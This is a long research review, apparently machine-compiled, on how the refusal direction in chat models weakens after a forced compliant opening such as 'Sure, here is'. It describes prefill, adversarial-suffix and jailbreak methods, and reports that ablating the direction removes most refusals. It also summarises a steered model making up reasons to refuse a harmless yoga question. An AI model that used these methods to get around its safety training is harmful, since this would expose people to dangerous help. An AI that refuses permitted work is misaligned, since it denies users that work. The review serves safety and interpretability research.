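# The refusal direction during a compliant response: how it weakens and what adding it back does

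## What the refusal direction is, and how it is measured and added

Companies train their chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. A refusal normally opens with "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", followed by a short explanation. But when the reply already begins with words such as "Sure, here is", the model will usually answer a request it would otherwise have refused. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested this on four small open models, and refusal of harmful requests fell to 5% or less in each.

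The model and the request are the same in both cases, so whatever normally produces the refusal must be missing or have no effect once the answer is under way. The best-studied candidate is the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity that is strong just before a refusal and causes refusals when researchers add it. Researchers can track this pattern during a reply and add it back partway to see whether the model stops. How to interpret these experiments depends on how researchers found the pattern.

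### Tokens, layers and the chat template

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the result of its computation to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a particular token and layer is called an activation. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

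Attention only runs backwards, so each activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. A prefill, which is a forced opening to the model's reply, comes after the request. As Kwon points out, the activations over the request are therefore identical with and without the prefill. If the model computed that the request was harmful, that result is still present in those activations while it complies.

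A chat template wraps each message in special tokens that users do not see. One marks the end of the user's turn, and a few more, called the assistant header, mark the start of the model's turn. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the activation at the last of these tokens. Because the template tokens come after the whole request and before any of the answer, they are the obvious place to look for a decision to refuse.

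### Finding the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked there in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. They used 128 harmful instructions from public safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. They ran each model on both sets, recorded the activations at the template tokens, averaged each set separately and subtracted one average from the other:

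r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Averaging removes most of the differences between individual requests, such as topic and wording, and subtracting removes what the two sets share. The remaining vector, r, is the average difference in the model's state when a request is harmful. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂, which is the refusal direction used in later measurements.

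The procedure yields one candidate for every template token and every layer, which makes 160 candidates in Llama-3 8B, with its five template tokens and 32 layers. To choose among them, the researchers needed a quick measure of refusal. They took the log-odds that the model's next token is one with which it typically begins a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". On 32 further harmful requests they looked for the candidate whose removal lowered this measure the most, subject to three conditions:

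- adding the candidate to harmless requests had to push the log-odds of refusal above zero;
- removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged;
- it had to come from the first 80% of the layers, since a direction from the last layers might do no more than block a particular word.

In nine of the 13 models, the selected direction came from the last template token. In the two Llama-3 models, it came from the token that closes the user's turn, four tokens earlier. The selected layers were between about a quarter and just over three quarters of the way through the model.

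The refusal direction is therefore computed only from activations before the reply begins. Anyone who measures it fifty tokens into an answer is assuming that it still means the same thing there.

### Measuring, adding and removing it

Three operations recur in the experiments on this subject. The first is measurement. The projection of an activation x onto the refusal direction is the dot product

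p = x · r̂

which gives a single number for how strongly the direction is present at that token. Activation addition changes the number by adding a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

x′ = x + αr̂

Here α sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues added r at its full natural length, which amounts to setting α to the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. Directional ablation removes whatever amount of the direction is present:

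x′ = x − (x · r̂)r̂

Suppose a model has only three numbers per token, and its average activation is (3.5, 4.5, 1) on harmful requests and (0.5, 0.5, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). An activation of (3, 4, 1) just before a refusal projects to 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5. An activation of (0.5, 0.25, 2) during a compliant response projects to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. To close the gap of 4.5, an experimenter adds 4.5 times the direction, which is (2.7, 3.6, 0). The result is (3.2, 3.85, 2), which projects to 1.92 + 3.08 = 5, the same as just before the refusal.

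The two activations still differ. The third number is 2 in one and 1 in the other, because adding along one direction doesn't change anything at right angles to it. In a real model, thousands of other dimensions keep the values that the compliant text produced, so matching the projection does not return the model to the state that precedes a refusal.

Ablation changes an activation only by as much of the direction as it contains. It turns (3, 4, 1) into (0, 0, 1), but would barely change an activation that had little of the direction to begin with. Addition and subtraction move every activation by the same amount, and this disturbance makes the model's predictions worse. When Arditi and colleagues subtracted r from Llama-3 8B, the model's average prediction error on its own replies to harmless requests rose from 0.195 to 0.441, while ablation raised it only to 0.213. Any experiment that adds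 a vector therefore needs a matched random control, which adds a random vector of the same length, to show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone.

### What the interventions did

Without intervention, the chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Ablating the direction at every layer and token made refusals rare. Llama-3 8B's refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of its replies that a separate safety classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%.

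Adding the vector instead made models refuse ordinary tasks in a test of 100 harmless Alpaca requests, and they made up reasons for refusing. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous because poses can strain the body. The effect varied widely between models. On the validation requests, addition raised the average log-odds of a refusal opening to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B (equivalent to a probability above 99.9%), but only to 0.13 in Llama-3 70B (about 53%).

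Later work has repeated the basic result on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that removing the direction in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B lowers refusal and adding it raises refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) separates refusals on safety grounds from refusals for lack of knowledge and computes a direction for each. Adding either direction generally increased refusal of prompts that the model otherwise accepted. The effect was largest in Llama models, moderate in Qwen and smaller in Gemma, so a weak effect in one model family may not predict the effect in another.

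The original test is a limited measure of a response in progress because Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot" anywhere. They show an example in which Qwen 72B opens with such a phrase and then gives the harmful outline anyway. They also used the safety classifier because phrase counting can mislabel replies in this way, and any later experiment that counts phrases has the same limitation.

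The larger limit is that they added the vector at one layer but at every token position in the request, the template and the reply as the model produced it. The model could have started refusing at the first word and then continued its own refusal. Success under these conditions is therefore no evidence for or against the vector working if added only at, say, the thirtieth token of an answer that had begun by complying.

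### A signal that weakens between tokens

The same paper contains an early sign that the refusal direction can be strong at one token and weak at a later one. The researchers studied one adversarial suffix, a string of text that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request, in Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They also ran 128 harmless requests for comparison.

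They measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token before the reply. This is the projection divided by the length of the activation, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The similarity was high for harmful requests alone and stayed high when a random suffix was added. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped to roughly the level of harmless requests.

The suffix comes after the request, so it cannot have changed the activations over the request. The researchers traced the loss to attention. Each layer contains many attention units, or heads, which bring in information from particular earlier tokens. The eight heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction at the last token, where the reply starts, attended mainly to the request. With the adversarial suffix in place, they attended to the suffix instead and no longer carried forward the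 information about the request, so their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply.

The researchers acknowledge that one suffix in one small model is thin evidence for a general rule. But the case does show that the strength of the refusal direction depends on the token position as well as the request, and that text after the request can interrupt the flow of information from one position to the next. A forced opening also comes after the request, so it may have the same effect.

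### Harm and refusal are different signals

The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of adding the vector. It is less clear what the vector represents, and Arditi and colleagues allow that it might be "harm" or "danger". They found that base models, which have had no chat or safety training and do not refuse, express the same direction on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Safety training apparently linked refusal to something the model already represented.

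Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal. Chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template.

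The informative cases are harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the last token of the request, the activations for these cases were close to those for other requests of the same kind, harmful or harmless. At the end of the template, they were close to those for other requests that got the same response, acceptance or refusal. Activations seemed to reflect harmfulness at the earlier position and whether the model would refuse at the later one.

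In a longer account of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers raise the objection to their own interpretation that the later position might also track harmfulness, with the model misjudging the requests it gets wrong. To address this, they extracted a harm direction at the last token of the request by taking the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two. They therefore appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for yes and "No" otherwise.

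For a request about baking a cake, the unmodified model answers "No". Adding the harm direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No". This second result is ambiguous, because "No" can also be the start of a refusal. For a harmful request, the unmodified model answers "Certainly", and slides by Zhao and colleagues show that adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". A vector that represented harmfulness should have produced "Certainly" in both cases. The refusal direction seems instead to push the model towards the words of a refusal, whatever the question.

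Other groups have found a similar separation. *LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) reports that the decision to answer and the judgement that a request is safe lie in nearly perpendicular directions. *HARC* (2026) finds separable directions for harmfulness and refusal across five model families. It also finds that models detect harmful content while writing it, sometimes after failing to detect the harm in the request.

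It is still debatable how separate the two signals are. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between them in Llama-2, but Kwon gives a reason not to rely on such figures. Kwon at first found a similarly low value and concluded that refusal depends on a feature unrelated to harm. Kwon withdrew that conclusion because the test requests included many that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Models often refuse these by mistake, which had pulled the estimated refusal direction towards alarming vocabulary. The question-and-answer test of Zhao and colleagues does not depend on a cosine, so it is better evidence that the two directions do different things.

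A single direction may not capture the whole decision to refuse, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) argues. Kwon tested this on 70 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B under a weak prefill, after which the model refused 41 and complied with 29. The best single direction, across all layers and the first few generated tokens, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.73. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random refused case above a random complied one, so 0.5 is guessing. A probe, a simple classifier that could use every dimension of the activation, reached about 0.85. With only 70 requests, the size of that gap is uncertain, and another small model, SmolLM2, showed no gap. Still, a model may retain some tendency to refuse even when the projection is low during a compliant response, and other interventions might restore refusal where adding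 one vector fails.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

Older evidence comes from models' outputs rather than their activations. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared chat models with their base models. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

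These stock openings account for much of the refusal behavior. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions on its own, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither model had safety training, but both had learned from ordinary text that a sentence that starts by declining goes on to decline.

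Qi and colleagues then took harmful answers to the same instructions and used KL divergence to measure, at each position, how much the chat model's next-token predictions differed from the base model's. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Safety training had changed how the models start a reply but left their continuations of a harmful answer mostly unchanged.

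This can look safe in testing because the probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero even if the second factor is still one. In that case, the model never gives the answer when it chooses the first token itself, but always completes it when that token is supplied.

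Ordinary training does little to correct the second factor. People who write example replies don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings it could learn to recover from. The Llama-2 and Gemma models in this study are now old, and several groups have since trained models to refuse later in a reply. The study still gives a plausible origin for the weakness, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model after a harmful opening.

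### Three explanations and what they predict

The refusal mechanism may still work in the middle of a response but not be triggered. If so, the refusal direction is weak at the response tokens, much as it was at the last token after the adversarial suffix, but the later layers would respond to it normally if it were present. Adding the direction at that point should then restore refusal, and a random vector of the same length should have much less effect. Adding the direction should also work when more response tokens have already been written.

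Alternatively, the model may act on the signal only near the start of a turn. Zhao and colleagues found that the template tokens are important, and safety training is concentrated in the first few words of a response, which both suggest this. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that information about harmfulness is much easier to read at assistant-header tokens than at the tokens of the generated answer, even when experimenters insert the header partway through. If so, the model would keep complying even if an experimenter raised the projection at a late token to the level that precedes a normal refusal. Inserting a new assistant header might still make it refuse.

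The text already written may also outweigh the signal. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, and a page of helpful instructions is strong evidence that more instructions come next. This tendency can also favor safety, and it was strong enough to keep base models declining after "I apologize, but I cannot". If this account is right, weakening the influence of the opening words, for instance by blocking attention to them, should help even without an added refusal signal. Kwon distinguishes two versions of the account: passive conditioning, in which the model continues the text as any language model would, and active suppression, in which something in the safety-trained model weakens the harm signal. A base model can help to tell them apart because it has no trained refusal to suppress.

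These accounts can all be partly true, and some results would fit more than one. For example, if adding the vector late works only at high strength, the trigger may have been missing, or the vector may have been just strong enough to overcome the text. If late addition fails, the result is also hard to interpret, because the vector comes from the template tokens and may be the wrong one for the middle of an answer.

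## Tracking the signal token by token after a forced "Sure, here is"

If the refusal direction disappears during a compliant response, measuring it at each token should show when. Kwon made a similar measurement in July 2026, using a related direction and short replies. The projection onto that direction was much lower after a forced opening, but Kwon's controls showed that the words of the opening could account for the drop. Other studies that measure activations position by position have the same problem to different degrees.

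### Refusal with and without the forced opening

Kwon tested four models from three families. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. Each model responded to the harmful requests freely, then again with its reply forced to start with "Sure, here is". Kwon counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list.

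Kwon also trained a harm probe for each model, a logistic regression that estimates the probability that a request is harmful from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The last two columns of the table show the probe's average score.

| Model | Refusal, no prefill | Refusal, with prefill | Harm score, harmful requests it answered | Harm score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 | 0.055 |
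| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.907 | 0.122 |

The effect was somewhat weaker in larger models. Refusal fell from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in Phi-3-medium (14B). The exact words mattered less than their tone. Kwon tried six affirmative openings, and refusal fell from 100% to between 0% and 37%, with most at 7% or below.

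A reply without a refusal phrase might still be evasive or meaningless, so Kwon also examined longer continuations for 50 requests per model. Of the 48 that Qwen2.5-1.5B did not refuse, an automatic rule flagged 36 as containing step-by-step harmful content, and reading the rest by hand raised the count to 45. In the other three models, 69% to 95% of the replies without a refusal gave substantive harmful help. Eight of SmolLM2's 50 replies contained broken text.

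### Why the harm score cannot fall

The harm scores in the table come from a probe applied to a token before the opening words. Later words cannot change earlier activations, so the scores are the same with any opening. The high scores in models that complied therefore don't show that the harm signal persisted through the prefill.

The scores do show that the models represented the requests as harmful before complying. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average score was 0.975 for requests it answered with the prefill and 0.966 for those it refused without one. These averages should be similar, because nearly every request changed from refusal to compliance and the two groups therefore contain mostly the same requests.

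A weaker opening gives a more useful comparison because the model refuses some requests and answers others. Kwon tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 70 harmful requests with the weak prefill "I understand you're asking". The refused requests tended to have higher harm scores than the answered ones, with an AUC of 0.63 at layer 12 and 0.72 at the best layer. The length of the request and the number of alarming words in it predicted almost nothing, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.54, and adjusting for them did not weaken the result. This suggests that the harm signal at the request still influences the reply, and that a strong opening overcomes it. The evidence is moderate, since there were only 70 requests and they also differed in topic and severity.

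### The projection at the first step

Kwon then projected the activations during generation onto the probe's direction to measure the signal in the reply. At the first step, the projection was 2.80 for harmful requests without a prefill, which the model went on to refuse. After "Sure, here is", it was 0.22.

The direction in this measurement is Kwon's harm direction, which consists of the weights of a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests. It differs from the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, which they selected for its effect on refusal. The two are probably related, since both come from comparing harmful and harmless requests near the end of the prompt. But a classifier can use any feature that separates its two groups, whether or not that feature affects refusal. The drop from 2.80 to 0.22 therefore shows at most that a harm signal weakened.

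Even that is doubtful, because Kwon repeated the measurement on the same harmful requests with two harmless openings. "Here's a fun fact:" gave −0.82, and "Sure, here is a poem about" gave −0.11. The model rarely refused after either opening (0% to 7% of the time).

The projection was highest after "Sure, here is". In a separate test, 47% of replies after that opening contained harmful instructions, compared with none after the poem opening. If the projection measured how far the model had moved towards giving harmful help, it should have been lowest after "Sure, here is". Kwon therefore classed the drop as confounded by content and based the study's conclusions on interventions.

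The reason for the confound is that the residual stream at each position begins with a vector for the token itself, called its embedding. The projection at position t is therefore a sum:

pₜ = (embedding of token t) · r̂ + (everything attention has added) · r̂ + (everything the MLPs have added) · r̂

The first term depends only on the word, while the other two reflect both the neighboring words and the request. A colon after "fun fact" and the word "is" after "here" can have different projections even if the same amount of information about the request reaches both. The readings of 2.80 and 0.22 come from different tokens with different text before them, so an unknown part of the gap is due to the words.

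### The signal also falls during refusals

In an earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) plotted a similar signal over whole exchanges with Vicuna 13B, an older chat model that is easy to manipulate. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with most of the wording intact, then averaged the difference in last-token activations across the pairs to get a harmfulness vector. They computed the cosine similarity between this vector and the activation at every token of the request and the reply.

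In their examples of ordinary refusals, the similarity was low at the start of the request and rose steeply towards its end. It stayed high during the first words of the refusal, then declined over the rest of the reply. The model was refusing throughout, so a decline does not by itself indicate compliance. Refusals commonly move from "I cannot" to an explanation and a safe alternative, and this change of wording may be enough to lower the similarity.

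One type of jailbreak in the study tells the model to write a refusal first and then answer anyway. Similarity to the refusal direction rose during the mock refusal and fell when the harmful answer began. The direction may partly represent the wording of a refusal, or the model may have briefly been in a refusing state. Either way, a high similarity at one token did not mean the model would still be refusing a sentence later.

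Ball and colleagues also compared 24 types of jailbreak at the last token of the request, where the average similarity without a jailbreak was 0.55. Most of the successful types lowered it substantially, but a low value was neither necessary nor sufficient for compliance. Asking for the answer as a Wikipedia article succeeded 67% of the time, yet lowered the similarity less than that success rate would suggest. Removing the vowels from a request made the similarity negative but rarely produced a harmful answer, possibly because Vicuna did not understand the text.

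All of these jailbreaks alter the request, so they can weaken the signal before the reply begins, which a prefill cannot do. The token-by-token plots also show selected examples rather than averages, so they illustrate the confound but don't measure its size.

### Strong and weak positions before the reply

The signal varies between positions even within a prompt. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, located the positions that matter with causal tracing, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the output. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-3B and pairs of requests that differ in one key word, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?" The procedure was as follows:

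1. Run the model on the harmful request and save its activations.
2. Run it on the harmless request, replacing the activations at one token, over three consecutive layers, with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the model now refuses the harmless request.

Copying activations from "How to make a" had no effect because they are identical in both runs. Copying them from the harmful word had a strong effect from the early layers onwards. The effect peaked at the next token, the question mark, in the middle layers. It then weakened over the template tokens and partly recovered at the last one. Averages over 40 pairs showed the same early peak and decline, and the layers where copying had the most effect were deeper for tokens further from the harmful word.

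This does not necessarily contradict the finding of Zhao and colleagues that refusal takes shape at the template tokens, because they compared activations between groups of requests, while Hu and colleagues tested whether copying one activation is enough to cause a refusal. A change at the question mark can reach the reply through every template token that follows it, while a change at the last template token has fewer routes. The weaker effect at the end may therefore partly reflect position, even if the refusal signal there is as strong.

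Hu and colleagues also found cases where the copied activation made "I'm sorry" more likely, but the model wrote "I'm happy" and went on to help. An experiment that measures only the probability of a refusal's first word can therefore overstate the effect. They traced the effects only to the end of the prompt, so their results don't show how these effects continue through a compliant response.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* used a refusal direction much closer to that of Arditi and colleagues. It took questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and asked them both as open questions and as multiple-choice questions with four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter. The researchers computed the refusal direction from a separate set of requests, as the difference between those the model refused and those it answered.

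In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers looked at questions that the model mostly refused in the open form. The cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 when these questions were open, but only 0.035 to 0.038 when they came with options. Harmless questions scored about 0.03, and a reference set of plainly harmful requests scored about 0.34. The researchers measured this five tokens from the end, at the token that closes the user's turn in Llama-3's template. That token is the same in both forms, so its embedding cannot explain the difference, but the text before it differed because one form included the options and the instruction.

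The researchers then tested the parts of the prompt separately and found that the instruction to give only a letter suppressed refusal. Adding it lowered the probability of a refusal opening from about 50% to 5%, while a sentence that merely introduced the question as multiple choice left it between 34% and 52%. Disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing a letter raised the probability of a refusal opening from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. Competition from letter selection accounts for some of the suppression in this model, but most of it remained with those ten heads disabled.

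The effect was much less clear in Qwen3-8B, where the similarities were close to zero in both forms and refusal did not return. In Llama-3.1-8B, at least, a required format can be enough to weaken the refusal direction before the model writes any of its answer. A forced opening also commits the model to a form of answer, so it may compete with refusal in a similar way, but this study did not test one.

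### The first words of refused and answered requests

Researchers have also taken measurements within replies, but most of these compare activations on different words. In the 2026 thesis *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu averaged the activations over the first eight tokens of each reply by Llama-3.2-1B. The harmful requests included adversarial suffixes that Xu had optimised to make the model begin with a word such as "Sure". The model still refused 752 of the 800 requests, and only 47 replies counted as clear harmful compliance.

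For each reply, Xu computed the distance to the five most similar refusals and the five most similar harmful answers in a training set. The difference between these distances separated refusals from harmful answers in a held-out test with an AUC of 0.960 at layer 9. The test included only 14 harmful answers, which were spread out and, on average, slightly closer to the refusals (2.91) than to the training examples of harmful answers (2.98). The score ranked replies well, but it was less reliable as a yes-or-no detector because many refusals scored similarly to the harmful answers.

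The high AUC is also less surprising than it looks, because refusals and compliant responses usually begin with different words, so a method that only recognised "I can't" would separate many of them. Xu's average over eight tokens cannot show whether a refusal signal was ever present in the harmful answers, or whether it faded between the first token and the eighth.

Xu then took the difference between the model's average activations for refusals and for harmful answers, and added it to the activations during generation. At the best strength, this eliminated 11 of the 14 harmful answers, replacing 9 of them with refusals, and the model still answered all 50 harmless requests. Xu did not run a matched random control. The addition also began at the start of the reply, so the model did not have to abandon an answer it had begun.

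In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful requests with longer, ready-made harmful answers and measured how unlikely each token was under the model. The first token was the least likely, and tokens became much more predictable once the first two were in place. From the second token to the eighth, the harmful answer was about as predictable under Llama-3-8B-Instruct as under its base model, and sometimes more so. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly changes the start of a reply.

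Zhang and colleagues also report that the activations of harmful and harmless replies become harder to tell apart as a harmful reply continues. Differences in wording cannot easily explain this, since they should make the replies easier to separate. One possibility is that the later steps of a harmful answer resemble ordinary instructions, and the model may represent the local text accurately but no longer represent its purpose. *HARC*, however, found that models can detect harmful content while they write it. Differences in models, texts and measures could explain the disagreement.

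### The closest thing to a full curve

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) provides the most direct measurement along a forced opening. It tracks separate refusal and harmfulness signals from the assistant header through each token of a prefill and into the text the model then writes. The study covers four recent open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B.

Their signals are based on words. A method called the Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in an activation at a middle layer would, on average, affect the model's output at that token and later ones. The researchers used it to find directions that promote words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and combined them into a refusal signal. Words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" gave the harmfulness signal. They then expressed each measurement relative to harmless requests:

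z = (c − μ) / σ

Here c is the cosine similarity between the activation and one of these directions, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over 500 harmless exchanges. A score of zero is therefore the average for harmless text. The header has its own baseline, and all reply tokens share another.

Both signals weakened during the prefill. By the end of it, the refusal signal had fallen to about the harmless level, while the harmfulness signal was still above its baseline and remained detectable as the model wrote the answer. When the prefill failed to produce a harmful answer, the refusal signal was stronger during generation. The researchers call the pattern refusal-state erosion. It fits the idea that the model keeps some information about harm but no longer has the signal that would turn it into a refusal.

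The harmless baseline makes these results easier to interpret than a raw projection, but the wording of the forced opening is still a confound. The baseline is an average over all tokens in ordinary answers to harmless requests, while the forced opening consists of particular words. If words that eagerly promise instructions score lower than the average token of a harmless answer, the refusal signal would look weaker after any request. Measuring the same opening after harmless requests would settle this.

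The refusal signal measures how strongly an activation promotes words like "sorry", now or later in the reply. Those words are unlikely after "Sure, here is", so a low score may partly reflect that the model is about to comply. A harmful answer may also mention dangerous things, which could keep the harmfulness signal high even if the model had lost the information from the request. Taking the difference between the two signals reduces these problems because both come from the same tokens, but the opening may still affect the refusal and harmfulness words differently.

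A literature search in December 2026 found no token-by-token measurement of the signal along the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues define it, over a long compliant response. The measurements above cover related directions, short openings, averages over several tokens, or positions before the reply.

### How to measure the signal cleanly

An experiment could remove most of the effect of wording by placing exactly the same response tokens after harmful and harmless requests. At each depth t, the quantity of interest is the difference between the two average projections:

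Dₜ = (mean projection at response token t after harmful requests) − (mean projection at response token t after harmless requests)

The token's embedding is the same in both terms, so it cancels out. So does any effect of the earlier response words that doesn't depend on the request. This leaves the effect of the request on the projection at that token.

The projection after harmful requests can fall close to zero while most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests remains. Suppose the projection at the assistant header is 2.8 after harmful requests and 0.3 after harmless ones, a difference of 2.5. At the last word of a forced opening, it is 0.2 after harmful requests. If the projection at that word is −1.8 after harmless requests, the difference is still 2.0, or 80% of its value at the header. If it is also 0.2 after harmless requests, the difference is zero and this direction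 carries no information about the request at that token. Kwon's measurements after harmful requests are not enough to tell which case holds.

A response that doesn't fit the request, such as instructions for making a weapon after a question about cake, could itself change the activations. With pairs of requests like those of Hu and colleagues, researchers can use neutral sentences that suit both, such as "Sure, here is a guide. Read all the steps before you begin." For longer and more realistic text, they could test each request with a harmful answer and with a harmless one. Comparing the four combinations would separate the effect of the request from the effect of the answer and show how much the mismatch matters.

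Placing the same refusal after harmful and harmless requests would provide one reference, showing how high the projection is during a refusal and how much of that comes from the refusal's wording. Random directions provide another, because two different requests will produce some difference along almost any direction. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the fairest random directions would come from taking two random groups of harmless requests and subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. The difference between harmful and harmless requests should be clearly larger along the refusal direction than along these.

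The signal might also move to another direction as the reply proceeds. To check, researchers could compute a new difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests at each token position, using the same response tokens, and test it on held-out requests. If the new direction separated the requests and the original one did not, the information would still be present, but along a different direction. Letting the model continue freely from each position would show whether its refusal rate changes along with any of these shifts.

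If Dₜ fell to the level of the random directions, that would be evidence that the trigger for refusal is missing at the response tokens. If Dₜ stayed close to its value at the header while the model kept complying, a missing trigger would be a poor explanation. The model might instead be unable to act on the signal at that depth, or the text already written might outweigh it.

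## Putting the assistant header back in the middle of a response

The refusal signal is normally strong at the assistant header, so if it is weak at the tokens of an answer, an experimenter can insert the header again. Researchers have done this partway through harmful answers, and many models then refused, even after hundreds of tokens. It is unclear whether a stronger refusal signal causes these refusals, because the header also marks the start of a new turn.

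### The template region before the reply

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025), Leong, Yin and colleagues tested how much refusal depends on the template region, the tokens between the end of the request and the first word of the reply. They used six chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama and Mistral families, and paired each harmful request from JailbreakBench with a harmless instruction of the same length in tokens.

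They first summed each head's attention from the last template token to the request and to the template separately, then compared harmful with harmless requests. Some heads shifted their attention from the request to the template when the request was harmful. One head in Llama-3-8B attended mainly to the noun "tea" in a harmless request, but to the word "assistant" in the header when the request was harmful.

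Attention to a token doesn't prove that the model relies on it, so the researchers also intervened on the value vectors, which hold the information that an attention head can move from one token to later ones. In prompts with a harmful request, they replaced the value vectors at either the request tokens or the template tokens with those from a harmless prompt. They then measured how far the activation at the last token moved towards its usual state before a compliant reply. Replacing the template values in a small number of heads moved it a long way. Replacing the request values had much less effect in most models, even across many heads.

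Hu and colleagues found weaker effects at the template tokens than just after the harmful word, but the activations they copied just after the word could also change the template tokens that followed. When Leong and colleagues replaced the values over the request, the template tokens kept the values already computed from the harmful version. Together, the results suggest that the template tokens collect information from the request and that the last token relies mainly on what they have collected.

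In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found signs of the same relay using a different method, sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as the sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands, and people can often recognize what a feature responds to. The researchers searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for features that lie close to the refusal direction and also affect the probability of a refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven categories of harmful request studied. The researchers called these refusal features and treated the category-specific ones as harm features.

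The refusal features were most active on the closing chat tokens. Suppressing the harm features reduced this activity by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random features reduced it by only 5% and 19%, although the random set was 100 times larger. So in both models, harm features influence refusal features that peak after the request ends. The autoencoders came from the base models, which is a limitation, but in Gemma they still reproduced the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86.

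Zhao and colleagues found that models refuse less when the template tokens are missing. Yeo and colleagues saw the same drop, but they attribute it to the unfamiliar format and not necessarily to the loss of refusal features. A header in the middle of an answer is also unfamiliar, so an experiment that inserts one needs to rule out that the unfamiliar format alone explains the result.

### Using the template signal during a reply

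Leong and colleagues tested whether the signal from the template region can also detect harmfulness in the reply. For each template position and layer, they computed a direction the way Arditi and colleagues computed their candidates for the refusal direction, but they used it as a probe for harmfulness, without selecting it for its effect on refusal. They applied it to the first 50 tokens of harmless replies and of harmful replies obtained with jailbreaks. In Llama-3-8B, directions from the middle layers separated the two with fairly high accuracy, which stayed steady over the 50 tokens. The replies also differed in topic and wording, so this accuracy may not reflect harmfulness alone.

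The researchers then used the direction to intervene while the model wrote. They added it only at tokens where the projection already exceeded a threshold λ:

x′ = x + αd if x · d > λ, and x′ = x otherwise

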